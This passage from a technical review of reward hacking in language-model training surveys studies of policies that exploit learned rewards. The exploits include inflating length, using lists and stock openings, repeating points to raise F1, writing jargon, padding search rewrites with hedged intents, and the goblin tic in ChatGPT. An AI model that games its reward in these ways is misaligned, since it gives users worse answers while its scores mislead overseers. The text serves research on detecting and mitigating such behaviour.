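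Singhal and colleagues suggest that a small set of easy pairs, in which the longer answer wins, has an outsized influence on training. This is plausible because the qualities that make an answer about magnets good have little to do with those that make an answer about beds good. What the reward model learns about content may therefore partly cancel out, while what it learns about length is the same every time. But the pattern they found doesn't establish the cause, since any reward model that relies on length will be most confident about pairs with a large difference in length, whatever led it to rely on length.

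A better test is to remove the easy pairs and retrain the reward model. The researchers kept about half of each dataset, choosing pairs on which the original reward model had low confidence. Policies trained with the new reward models wrote 141 tokens on WebGPT, 244 on Stack and 97 on RLCD, a substantial reduction only on WebGPT. They lost to ordinary PPO on WebGPT and Stack, winning 44% of comparisons on each, and tied with it on RLCD. When the researchers instead removed the low-confidence pairs, the remaining data still produced a strong length correlation.

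A larger model didn't solve the problem either. Reward models built on a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 were only slightly more accurate. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model, also lengthened the answers, to 164 tokens on WebGPT, 248 on Stack and 68 on RLCD. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that length bias has persisted in more recent reward models.

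The direction of the length bias depends on what the labels reward. Singhal and colleagues also trained a reward model on comparisons that Anthropic had collected to make models less harmful. Among answers to the same prompt, its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length. PPO against this model didn't make answers longer, perhaps because a short refusal is often the most harmless reply. In other experiments, training with a reward for factual accuracy made summaries shorter.

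### What happens when the data are balanced

An obvious remedy is to remove the preference for length from the data. The researchers grouped pairs by the difference in length between the two answers. If, for example, the preferred answer was 20 tokens longer in more pairs than it was 20 tokens shorter, they discarded some of the pairs where it was longer until the numbers matched.

Balancing the data worked well on Stack. The policy's answers shrank to 148 tokens, shorter than the starting model's, and beat ordinary PPO's 257-token answers in 57% of comparisons. On RLCD, the reward still correlated strongly with length after balancing, and the policy won only 44% of comparisons. The study gives no result for a policy trained on balanced WebGPT data.

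Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, later tried balancing on WebGPT with a different 7-billion-parameter model. The correlation between reward and length fell from 0.51 to −0.11, but accuracy also fell, from 62% to 59%. The reward model's error rate dropped from 64% to 37% when labellers had preferred the shorter answer, but rose from 19% to 44% when they had preferred the longer one. The resulting policy averaged 125 tokens, compared with 198 for its starting model. It lost to ordinary PPO in 45% of comparisons and won 25%.

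The slightly negative correlation hints that balancing can overshoot. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible explanation. It analyses DPO with a score that is a weighted sum of features. Length gains weight if preferred answers are longer on average, but its weight also depends on any correlation between length and real quality, even if preferred and rejected answers have the same average length.

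With one feature for quality and one for length, a condition that holds at the end of training is

S · w_quality + V · w_length = (2/β) · m

The two w terms are the weights that training adds to the features. V is the average squared difference in length between the answers in a pair, and m is how much longer the preferred answer is on average. S is the average product of the difference in quality and the difference in length, and it is positive if longer answers tend to be better. Balancing the data sets m to zero, which leaves

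w_length = −(S/V) · w_quality

If longer answers tend to be better, S is positive and length gets a negative weight. In the balanced data, longer answers have better content but win only half the time, so the model that best fits these choices penalises length. For length to get no weight, the preferred answers would have to be somewhat longer on average.

This account fits the balanced policies on Stack and in Bu and colleagues' experiment, which both wrote less than their starting models, though neither study tested it. It is also an approximation that holds when score differences are small. It fits RLCD less well. RLCD's reward model may have learned features that accompany length, such as an eager tone or extra suggestions. The reward could then rise with length even if length itself had no weight.

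### When length carries information

Bu and colleagues object to treating length as a bias, arguing that people reasonably want different amounts of text for different questions. Someone who writes "Explain to me like I'm five" probably wants a fuller answer than someone who asks what gives garlic its spice. A reward model that ignores length would therefore misjudge some of labellers' real preferences. Moya and colleagues instead assume that length never affects what people prefer if the content stays the same. The two positions are closer than they sound, because the longer answers in Bu and colleagues' examples also contain more content.

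In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the effect of length from that of information, using GPT-4 as the judge. When they pasted three copies of an answer together, adding length but no information, the result lost to the original. Answers padded with broad, unrelated detail also lost. Answers prompted to be comprehensive beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones. The judge seems to have responded more to the information in long answers than to their length.

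In the length-only experiment, a policy that stays close to the starting model can't easily reach its target length by pasting the same text three times. It has to write the longer answers that the starting model would have written, and those usually contain more information. Some of the policy's 56% to 64% win rate may therefore reflect better answers. Singhal and colleagues accept that human raters may legitimately prefer longer and more informative outputs.

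However, more information only improves an answer if it's true. AlpacaFarm shows how its models answered when asked who made Berlin. The starting model replied in one sentence that the German people had. After PPO on simulated preferences, the model wrote a long paragraph claiming that Celtic tribes founded the city and that the Romans conquered it and renamed it "Berlinium", none of which happened. AlpacaFarm reports that longer responses did better with human judges, but it was unclear whether training had improved the models' knowledge or faithfulness.

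The Stack results are the best evidence on how far the objection holds. Length clearly could help there, because some of the starting model's answers were little more than a list of links, and training on the length-only reward produced better ones. Yet the policy trained on balanced data did better than ordinary PPO while giving far shorter answers, even though the judges probably favoured longer ones. Another change to the data improved the answers without shortening them. The researchers added pairs in which a rejected answer to the right question ranked above a preferred answer to a different question, which teaches a reward model to check for relevance. The resulting policy averaged 256 tokens, almost the same as ordinary PPO, and won 58% of comparisons.

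The Stack preferences therefore contained information about quality that the ordinary reward model had not learned. Quality may be easier to learn from upvotes on a technical site, since a solution that doesn't work is likely to get fewer of them. On WebGPT, the same added pairs cut the answers to 139 tokens and left the judges almost evenly split, while on RLCD they led to longer answers that lost to ordinary PPO.

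## List formats, stock openings and repeated text

A reward model can also favour certain layouts or phrasings. If only one reward model has that preference, training several and averaging their scores should weaken it, because a policy gains little from an error the other models don't share. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) tested such ensembles and found that they reduced reward hacking but left several surface exploits in place.

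### Twenty-five reward models for each task

The researchers, who worked at Google, pretrained a language model called T5 five times from scratch. The runs differed only in their random seed, which determined the initial parameters and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each of the five models five times, again with different seeds, to get 25 reward models per task. They did this at three sizes, with 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters, and for three tasks:

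- summarising Reddit posts, with human preference labels;
- replying as an assistant in a conversation, with human labels for helpfulness;
- summarising news articles, with a reward for factual consistency. The reward model for this task had learned to judge whether one text follows from another, so it used no preference labels.

On held-out data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. The 770-million-parameter models for Reddit averaged 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. But the models often disagreed about new responses. When two 3-billion-parameter models each chose the best of 64 summaries, they made the same choice 43% of the time if they came from the same pretraining run and 26% if they came from different runs.

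These choices also show how much of an apparent improvement depends on the reward model used to score it. On average, a 3-billion-parameter reward model gave 0.67 points to a random summary and 2.88 to the highest-scoring of 64, a gain of 2.21. For the same summaries, reward models pretrained with different seeds gave an average gain of 1.68, about a quarter less.

Each ensemble combined five reward models, using either the mean of their scores or a more cautious rule such as the median. The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on differences between scores, so each model's scores for a prompt could be offset by a different constant. These offsets would make the median largely meaningless, though not the mean, so the researchers added a small training penalty that pulled the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

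The table shows gold scores, assigned by a larger reward model, for conversation policies trained against the smallest reward models. The ensembles used the mean of their members' scores, and a lower β means a weaker KL penalty.

| Reward | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 1.43 | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Five from the same pretraining run | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Five from different pretraining runs | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.22 |

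Ensembles from different pretraining runs clearly helped, but the gold score still fell under the weakest penalty. It did not fall when these ensembles used larger reward models. However, the gold model was trained on the same labels as the ensembles, so it could share their errors. A prompted PaLM 2 judge that had no exposure to those labels revealed more reward hacking.

### Five habits that survived averaging

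Eisenstein and colleagues then found five ways in which the trained policies' writing had moved far from both the starting model's writing and the labelled data. All five appeared even when the reward was the average score of five reward models from different pretraining runs.

In conversations, about 8% of the labelled answers were in list format, but the share among the policy's answers rose to roughly 50% during training. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and so did the longest sequence of characters that a summary shared with its post. Under the factuality reward, news summaries became shorter and contained many fewer numbers.

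The rise in lists is surprising because labellers showed no obvious preference for them, with lists making up about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers. But a very small reward bonus could produce the jump. If the starting model writes lists 8% of the time, lists differ from other answers only by a fixed bonus b, and training reaches the best balance of reward and KL divergence, then training multiplies the odds of a list by e^(b/β). Moving from 8% to 50% requires a factor of 11.5, so at this run's β of 0.05 the bonus would be 0.05 × log 11.5, or about 0.12 points.

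In the Bradley-Terry formula, a difference of 0.12 points means that labellers pick the list 53% of the time. If labellers did this and 8% of all answers were lists, lists would make up 8.4% of the preferred answers and 7.6% of the rejected ones. Both figures round to 8%, so a preference large enough to explain the exploit could easily go unnoticed in the data.

The copying result is harder to interpret because the paper's text describes the shared sequence as a subsequence, which can skip characters, while a figure caption describes it as a substring, which can't. If it is a subsequence, a summary twice as long would probably share about twice as many characters with the post without copying more heavily. A longer shared substring would mean that the policy was copying longer passages.

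It is also unclear how much harm some of these habits did. The Reddit summaries were far longer than even those that labellers preferred, which is good evidence that the policy had moved outside the range of the data. But the study didn't measure how each habit affected quality on its own, and a list may be the best reply to a request for book recommendations. The ensemble-trained summaries got their highest gold-model scores at the weakest KL penalty, the setting at which they doubled in length, so those scores can't settle the question.

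The loss is clearer in the news summaries. A summary with fewer specific claims is less likely to contradict the article, so the policy could earn the factuality reward by telling readers less. Ensembles improved the scores only slightly on this task. The researchers suspect that every reward model led the policy to the same simple strategy of writing short summaries.

### Why reward models agree on some errors

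Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, had already identified three reasons why a learned reward might favour bad text:

- Noise-induced spurious correlation: labelling errors happen to coincide with some pattern, and the reward model learns to reward it.
- Naturally occurring spurious correlation: a pattern accompanies good text in the data without making it good.
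- Covariate shift: during training, the policy starts to produce text unlike anything the reward model learned from.

In one demonstration, a text generator exploited a spurious link between the word "conduct" and high reward. The reward rose, but BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference text, didn't improve.

An ensemble offers little protection against the first two causes if its members learn from the same labels, because they are all trained on the same errors and correlations. It can help with covariate shift, but only if the members score unfamiliar text differently.

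Suppose five reward models give an off-topic answer scores of 3, 0, −1, −1 and −1. A policy trained against the first model alone would learn to produce such answers. Taking the mean of the five scores gives 0 and taking the median gives −1, so either method removes most or all of the incentive.

Suppose the five models have all learned to favour length, with bonuses of 0.16, 0.18, 0.20, 0.22 and 0.24 points per 100 extra words. For an answer with 1,000 extra words, the mean bonus is 2.0 points and the standard deviation is 0.28. One of the cautious rules that Eisenstein and colleagues tested subtracts the standard deviation from the mean, which leaves a bonus of 1.72 points, or 3.43 points at 2,000 extra words. The standard deviation grows with length, but the mean grows in the same proportion, so the longer answer still gets the larger bonus.

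The researchers give a similar explanation for their five exploits. Ensembles estimate uncertainty well for answers near the boundary between good and bad, but they tend to underestimate it for examples far from the training data. Optimisation can lead the policy to produce answers on which all the reward models make the same mistake. The researchers suggest methods that account for an answer's distance from the preference data, so that unfamiliar text would count as uncertain even when the reward models agree.

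An error can survive averaging even if the reward models in an ensemble don't all share it to the same degree. When the researchers trained a separate policy against each of the five reward models, only three of the policies wrote lists about half the time. The policy trained on the average reward also did so, presumably because the three corresponding reward models gave lists a large enough bonus.

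### Answers that begin with "Unfortunately"

Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, checked their trained policies for stylistic shortcuts. They had GPT-4o score batches of responses from 0 to 1 for token-level artefacts (such as odd punctuation, repeated tokens or nonsense) and, separately, for stylistic regularities (such as a templated structure or the same opening in many responses). They averaged the two scores to get an overall reward-hacking score.

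The smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, had the most pronounced template. Nearly all its responses opened with "Unfortunately", continued with "I must inform you" or "I must disclose", and later changed direction with "However". The pattern was weaker in the Llama models, where analysis with GPT-4o found "Certainly" as an opening and closings such as "Would you like additional information?" Token-level artefacts were rare in these models.

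Many of the responses that began with "Unfortunately" were truthful. The researchers take the opening as a sign that the model had learned a shortcut that earned a high reward whatever the content. But the prompts often contained unwelcome facts that the model could reveal or hide, and "Unfortunately, I must disclose" is a natural way to begin an honest answer. The reward may have come from the disclosure rather than the opening. Scoring the same answers with and without their first sentence would help distinguish these explanations.

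The result also shows why an overall score can obscure the use of a template. A policy that writes fluently but uses the same structure every time could score 0 for artefacts and 1 for style, which average to only 0.5.

### Repetition within an answer and across answers

Repetition within a single response and repetition across many responses need different measurements. A reader can see that one response gives the same advice three times, but has to read answers to many prompts to notice that the model keeps opening with "Unfortunately".

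A simple measure of repetition within a response is the share of its n-grams that occurred earlier in the text. The sentence "Keep it dry and keep it cool and keep it dry" contains ten pairs of consecutive words (2-grams). Six are distinct, so the other four, or 40%, are repeats. Longer texts tend to reuse more phrases, so this measure works best for comparing responses of similar length.

Detecting sameness across prompts requires a collection of responses. Eisenstein and colleagues used a text-matching rule to count answers that contained lists, and Hollinsworth and colleagues used a judge that read responses in batches. In *Antislop*, Paech compared how often phrases occur in model output and in human writing, and found that some patterns were over 1,000 times more frequent in the model output. This shows how distinctive the phrases are, but finding out whether reinforcement learning caused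 them would require comparing the model's output before and after that training.

Reward models usually score one response at a time, so they can in principle detect a paragraph that appears twice in a response, but not that the policy has used the same opening for a thousand other prompts. If the opening earns even a small bonus, nothing in the reward discourages the policy from using it everywhere. Using it everywhere also concentrates the policy's probability on a few words.

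A repetition penalty that discourages words already present in a response won't remove a stock opening, because each response uses it only once. Paech instead fine-tunes a model to make particular tokens less likely at the points where it has produced a pattern from a list of unwanted ones. This cut the patterns by 90% while maintaining or improving results on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and creative writing. DPO suppressed the patterns less and made the vocabulary less varied. Because Paech's method relies on a list, it can't correct a template that nobody has noticed.

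### How repeated critiques raised a score

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* describes a model trained to write critiques. The researchers first rewarded recall, the share of a human critic's points that also appeared in the model's critique. Extra points can't lower recall, so the model learned to write far too many, and its training reward rose while its benchmark results got worse. The researchers then used a reward meant to discourage padding, but the model learned to repeat itself.

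Recall had looked like an excellent measure beforehand. The researchers had labelled 49 critiques by hand as correct or incorrect and compared several automatic measures with those labels. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the scorer and all the human critic's points included, recall agreed with the labels 94% of the time. F1, which combines recall and precision, agreed 86% of the time. The sample is small, but the result illustrates how a measure can be accurate on existing text and still be easy to exploit in training.

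The researchers switched to F1 and counted only the main points. F1 includes precision, the share of the model's points that match a human one, so irrelevant points now lowered the score, but copies of a relevant point could still raise it. If the human critic makes two points and the model makes four, one of which matches, recall is 1/2, precision is 1/4 and F1 is 0.33. If the model then repeats the matching point five times and the scorer counts every copy, precision rises to 6/9 and F1 to 0.57.

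The process reward was 1 if F1 exceeded 0.5 and 0 otherwise, so the copies in this example would raise it from 0 to 1. The paper doesn't explain exactly how the scorer counted repeated points, but its fix, having the scorer check for repetition first, is consistent with this mechanism. The reward formula also counted the process reward only when the model's final verdict was correct, but repetition evidently still raised the reward.

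### Repetition in short stories

In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Qwen3-4B was trained to write short fiction using a language-model judge's scores. The RaR method, which scored each story against a fixed rubric, or list of criteria, raised the n-gram repetition score by 18%. Some of the resulting stories also contained fragments of other languages or strings of symbols mid-sentence.

During this training, the reward climbed almost to its maximum, but the win rate against the starting model did not consistently improve. The trained model still won 57.5% of comparisons in one benchmark, with GPT-5.2 as the judge. The evidence therefore shows that its stories became more repetitive and that much of the later gain in reward came without a matching gain in quality, but not that the stories became worse overall.

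The paper's own method brought the repetition score 35% below the starting model's. It compares each story with others written for the same prompt, one criterion at a time, and bases the story's reward on the share of comparisons it wins. It adds a new criterion every 100 steps. Professional annotators preferred this model's stories to the starting model's 70.5% of the time, so the stories became better as well as less repetitive.

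The researchers argue that comparisons are harder to exploit than absolute scores because the average reward within a group is fixed at one half. This may be only part of the explanation, since GRPO already subtracts the group's average when it uses absolute scores. The changing criteria may matter as much, and the published repetition scores don't separate the two effects. Those scores come from a public tool called slop-score, whose formula the paper doesn't give, so they are more useful for comparing these three models than for judging how repetitive any of them is.

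### Warning signs during training

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes repetition hacking from a practitioner's perspective. The reward stays flat or rises, KL divergence rises, and the score from an independent language-model judge falls. The responses turn into loops or nonsense, usually between steps 50 and 150. Verma attributes this to a weak KL penalty combined with a reward that includes surface features, such as length, keywords or format, that degenerate text can satisfy.

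The book recommends a KL coefficient of at least 0.005, a repetition penalty and a penalty for overlong answers. This advice comes from training on one or a few GPUs, mostly with rewards that a program can check, so it may not transfer to a large run with a learned reward model. Verma treats a policy that gives identical responses to the same prompt as a separate failure. When this happens, all the rewards within a group are equal, so GRPO has no differences to learn from.

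None of the signs is conclusive alone. KL divergence rises whenever a policy learns something new, and a flat reward may just mean training has finished. The fall in the independent judge's score is the most informative sign, provided the judge doesn't share the reward model's biases. The critique-writing model fits the pattern fairly well, since its process reward rose while its reward for correct verdicts fell.

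These signs are much less likely to reveal a stock opening. A policy that begins every answer with "Unfortunately" can still be fluent and truthful, so a judge that reads one answer at a time may miss the repetition.

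## Rewarded words: strings of jargon and ChatGPT's goblins

When a reward favours particular words, it can do much more or much less harm than a stock opening, which takes up one sentence and leaves room for an answer. In one set of experiments, jargon replaced the answers entirely, while ChatGPT just mentioned goblins now and then.

### Jargon in place of answers

In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used PPO to train two language models, Gemma2-2B and Llama3-8B. Their preference data came from UltraFeedback, whose preferences come from GPT-4's ratings, and the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, which Anthropic collected from people.

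One prompt asked for presentation slides on VLSI (packing very many transistors onto a chip) in aerospace and defence, including an introduction and an overview. The Gemma policy trained on UltraFeedback began, "In enchanting architectural mosaics, fuse captivating cosmic threads", and went on to "adaptive aeronautical nebulae" and "holographic compass landmarks". A few words relate to the topic, but the response contains no slides and almost no meaning. Similarly, when asked how creative leaders can keep their decisions in line with their organisation's values, the Llama policy trained on the same data produced a string of terms about GDPR-compliant audit records, blockchain timestamps and SharePoint backups.

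The two policies trained on HH-RLHF wrote readable answers that drifted off topic. One was asked to compare the price of a Caribbean trip with one to Las Vegas, and its sample answer in the paper praised Caribbean beaches without mentioning prices or Las Vegas. The other, asked for salty things to put in oatmeal, included maple syrup in its list, then moved on to sleep, red meat and fresh air. The type of failure therefore varied with the preference data and not the base model, though four hand-picked answers are weak evidence for a pattern.

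As a precaution, the researchers removed from UltraFeedback every pair in which either answer contained the string "confidence", a marker that a reward model could learn to favour. They also deducted 0.01 points for each token beyond 300, so a 500-token answer lost 2 points. The policy still found other words that raised its reward.

To see when the training went wrong, Fu and colleagues tracked the proxy reward alongside the trained model's win rate against the starting model. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged each pair of answers in both orders. For the Gemma policy trained on UltraFeedback, the win rate collapsed once the proxy reward passed about 6, while the reward kept climbing.

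### A bounded reward

A raw score such as 6 can't be compared across reward models, but the researchers also used a measure that can be compared more easily. They took the score of the policy's response, subtracted the score of a reference response that the starting model had written for the same prompt, and applied the sigmoid function. This gives the reward model's predicted chance that a judge would prefer the policy's response. The prediction matched the real win rate fairly well up to about 0.8, a lead of 1.39 points over the reference response. Beyond that, the real win rate suddenly dropped.

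Their remedy, Preference As Reward (PAR), trains the policy on the predicted preference instead of the raw score:

reward = sigmoid(r − r_ref)

Here r is the score of the policy's response and r_ref that of the reference response. By default, PAR averages this quantity over ten reference responses, but a single one worked about as well. The policy starts out level with the reference model, where the sigmoid is steepest, so early improvements raise the reward a lot and later ones very little. A response that scores six points above the reference gets a reward of 0.998, and a seventh point adds only 0.0016.

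The coefficient on the KL penalty in these experiments was 0.005, so a gain of 0.0016 offsets the penalty for making a response about 1.4 times as likely. Under the raw reward, the same extra point would offset the penalty for making it e^200 times as likely, so the penalty would set effectively no limit.

Fu and colleagues compared PAR with several other remedies after one pass through the training prompts. The table shows the results for Gemma trained on UltraFeedback, again with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures the win rate against the starting model, and MT-Bench scores conversations out of 10.

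| Training | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.4% | 1.93 |
| Rewards clipped around a running mean | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| Weights of five reward models averaged | 63.2% | 4.73 |
| Rewards rescaled to between 0 and 1 | 70.9% | 4.88 |
| PAR | 75.4% | 5.06 |

Clipping probably failed because its limits were one standard deviation above and below the running mean, so the ceiling rose with the policy's scores. Rescaling each reward relative to the lowest and highest so far worked much better. Dividing every reward by 20 shifts the balance between reward and KL penalty just as multiplying the penalty by 20 would, and the researchers also improved the win rate by raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1. But PAR had a higher win rate than the run with the stronger penalty at a similar proxy reward, so the shape of the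 sigmoid seems to help too.

The paper reports that PAR beat competing methods on AlpacaEval 2.0 by at least five points, but its lead over rescaling was 4.4. It also presents a theorem that the sigmoid gives the policy's updates the lowest variance of any smooth increasing function with values between 0 and 1. This can't be right as stated, because half the sigmoid is also such a function and cuts the variance to a quarter. The evidence for PAR is therefore its experiments, which are fairly persuasive. PAR kept its win rate over a second pass through the prompts, while rescaling and weight averaging did not.

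PAR slows the exploit but doesn't remove its cause. If the reward model scores jargon above a plain set of slides, the jargon will still score higher after the sigmoid, because the sigmoid is an increasing function and preserves the ranking. The formula also doesn't stop the policy at a predicted preference of 0.8, where the slope is still 64% of its maximum. With Llama3-8B and HH-RLHF, the PAR policy kept its win rate above 60% from step 10,000 to step 30,000 but showed signs of reward hacking near the end.

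The choice of algorithm matters too. When Fu and colleagues trained Gemma on UltraFeedback with GRPO, the win rate also fell late in training, but the proxy reward fell with it, so someone watching the reward would have seen that something was wrong.

### Search queries that named several intents

The aerospace answer included a little of the user's topic but did not address the request. In a video search engine, the request remained intact, with extra words around it.

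Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CoRe*, describe a 7-billion-parameter model that researchers at TikTok built to rewrite search queries. A user watches a video and then types a query. The model uses the video as context to write a fuller query, and the search engine uses that rewrite as an additional signal when it ranks results. Nobody can reliably label the best rewrite, so the reward comes from the engine's own relevance model, which scores how well each video matches a query:

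base reward = (P^1.1 / N) × (P / R)^0.05

P is the rewrite's average relevance to videos that users clicked, N is its relevance to videos they saw and ignored, and R is its relevance to five random videos. For each query, the policy samples 30 rewrites. A method related to DPO then trains the policy to prefer the two highest-scoring rewrites to the two lowest-scoring ones.

During a pilot deployment, the policy learned to append clauses to its query rewrites that named several possible intents. In an invented example, a user watches a wildlife clip and searches for "jaguar". A plain rewrite might be "jaguar hunting in the wild", but the policy might add "or jaguar car review or jaguar logo history".

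Wen and colleagues trace the reward for these clauses to a mild bias in the relevance model, which gave higher scores when a query and a video shared more words. The bias alone might have raised P and N equally, but the extra keywords raised P slightly and left N almost unchanged, because the videos users clicked typically covered more intents than the ones they ignored in the same session. If a clause raised P from 0.50 to 0.51 and changed nothing else, the base reward would rise by 2.3%.

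A length limit then hid how far the policy had gone. The search engine uses at most 30 tokens of a rewrite, so the researchers had the relevance model score the same truncated text. A rewrite cut off in the middle of its third intent could therefore score as well as one that had ended naturally. Average length was also a poor warning sign because it couldn't exceed 30 tokens. It rose slowly from week to week while the reward-based measures kept improving, but the share of rewrites that hit the cap rose much more sharply.

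### A penalty of three per cent

The researchers multiplied the base reward by two further factors, one for each problem:

reward = base reward × min(25/L, 1)^0.05 × 0.98^cut

L is the length in tokens, and cut is 1 if the rewrite hit the cap and 0 otherwise. The first factor penalizes length beyond 25 tokens, and the second penalizes hitting the cap. Both penalties are small: a 28-token rewrite that ends by itself loses 0.6% of its reward, while a truncated 30-token rewrite loses 2.9%. They still turn the hedged query's 2.3% gain in the example into a net loss of about 0.7%. A truncated clause now has to raise P by roughly 2.6% to offset its penalty.

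To test the penalty, the researchers trained two models on the same week of data and evaluated both on the following week.

| Measure | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 27.56 | 22.89 |
| Share of rewrites that hit the cap | 82% | 38% |
| Average relevance to clicked videos (P) | 0.374 | 0.394 |
| Full reward | 1.334 | 1.352 |
| Entropy over the ten likeliest next tokens | 0.441 | 0.508 |

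If every rewrite that hit the cap was 30 tokens long, the remaining ones averaged about 16 tokens without the penalty and 19 with it. The overall average fell because fewer rewrites hit the cap, and those that finished before reaching it may have become longer. The penalised model also spread its choices slightly more widely at each step (last row).

The gain in full reward is less impressive than it looks, because the paper's definition of full reward includes the penalty. Far fewer of the penalised model's rewrites hit the cap, and at 2.9% each, that difference alone accounts for a gain of about 1.3%, the whole recorded increase.

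P includes no penalty, so its rise is better evidence of improvement. The rise is also odd, because hedging had supposedly spread by raising P. Perhaps an extra clause helped a rewrite beat the policy's other attempts at the same query but left less room for a precise clause. Each side had only one training run, so chance could also explain part of the difference.

After the pilot, Wen and colleagues kept the penalty and used an automatic check each week to decide whether to deploy the retrained model. A candidate had to improve on three measures based on the reward and stay within set bounds on four others, including length and the share of rewrites that hit the cap. Over five months, 4 of 20 candidates failed the check, 3 of them only because they fell outside the bounds. The reward was flat in these three cases, so they are examples of drift in the model's output rather than further exploits.

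### How goblins entered ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a much milder habit in ChatGPT, which has hundreds of millions of users. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. In November 2025, users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of creatures asked for these to be included. After GPT-5.1's launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

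The account's text doesn't give the rates behind these percentages, so the words could still have been rare. A rise from 4 to 11 mentions per 100,000 answers would also be a 175% increase. OpenAI did not find the numbers especially alarming at the time.

Mentions of the creatures became more common again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found where they were concentrated. Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, including "Nerdy", which was instructed to be a playful, enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its "goblin" mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

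That concentration doesn't show that training was responsible, since instructions to be playful could bring out goblins by themselves. OpenAI therefore used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, it tended to score outputs with either word higher.

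The 76.2% measures how widespread the preference was, not how large. Outputs with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, and the playfulness may have raised their scores. Rescoring the same outputs with the creatures removed would help to separate the two effects. The distinction hardly matters for the policy, though, because the covariance formula for early training depends on the average scores of responses with and without the word, whatever the reason for those scores.

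### How the habit spread

OpenAI applied this reward only when the model was using the Nerdy instructions. But as creature words became more common in those samples, they increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without the instructions.

A proportional increase would still leave the word rare outside the Nerdy personality. If 1 in 100 Nerdy answers and 1 in 10,000 other answers mentioned goblins, tripling both rates would give 3 in 100 and 3 in 10,000. We would expect roughly this pattern if training had raised the model's underlying tendency to use the word by a similar amount in every context. All the personalities share one set of parameters, so an update for one can easily change the others.

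Goblins could also spread through reused training data. Developers often use a model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns by imitation. If some of those outputs mention goblins, the next model learns to mention them before any reward is applied, and its own outputs may then be used as further examples. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". It also identified mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

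GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. This fits the idea that the habit had passed into the training data. OpenAI's account doesn't compare models trained with and without examples that mention these creatures, so it's unclear how much of the increase came from the data and how much from reinforcement learning.

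### What OpenAI changed and disclosed

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered training data containing creature words. GPT-5.5 had already started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to the model's prompt in Codex.

The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reprints the instruction, which begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" and makes an exception only for creatures clearly relevant to the request. It became public when OpenAI posted the prompt on GitHub, and it appeared there twice, according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*. Such an instruction suppresses the words without changing what the model has learned. OpenAI also published a command that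 launches Codex without the instruction.

OpenAI's account doesn't say whether the "reward signal" it describes was a reward model trained on human preferences, a language model judging each output, or something else. Playfulness is hard to capture in a fixed rule, so some kind of learned judge seems likely. If that judge worked from a list of criteria, the goblins would more closely resemble exploits of rubric rewards, where a short text can satisfy every item without doing the task. The account also omits the learning algorithm, the weight of the Nerdy reward, the number of datasets in the audit and the average size of the bonus.

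OpenAI also doesn't give a gold score. It writes that a single "little goblin" could be "harmless, even charming", and that the problem didn't show up as a falling evaluation score. A user who chose a playful assistant may have liked the first goblin. The case for calling this reward hacking is therefore weaker than for the aerospace jargon. It rests on the repetition and on goblins appearing in conversations where nobody had asked for a playful style.

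### What a single answer would reveal

The aerospace answer has jargon in place of content, and anyone who asked for slides would immediately see that it contains none. DeepSeek-V3 also detected this, which is why the win rate fell almost to zero.

A hedged search query is harder to judge. It still includes the user's likely intent, though that intent shares 30 tokens with others, and naming three intents in one rewrite might be a sensible response to an ambiguous query. A rewrite that breaks off in mid-clause looks more suspicious. But users see only the ranked videos, not the rewrite, so detecting the exploit depended on engineers counting how often rewrites hit the cap.

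A complete and correct answer can still mention a goblin in one metaphor. *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurring expression that is only weakly tied to what the situation calls for. Identifying a tic, like identifying a stock opening, takes repeated observations, either in comparable contexts or within a long conversation.

It can take many observations to notice that a word has become more common. Suppose "goblin" originally appeared in 1 in 10,000 answers and then rose by 175%. Someone who read 500 answers from the new model would have only a 13% chance of seeing the word at all. In a million answers, the count would rise from about 100 to about 275, which would be hard to miss for anyone counting that word.

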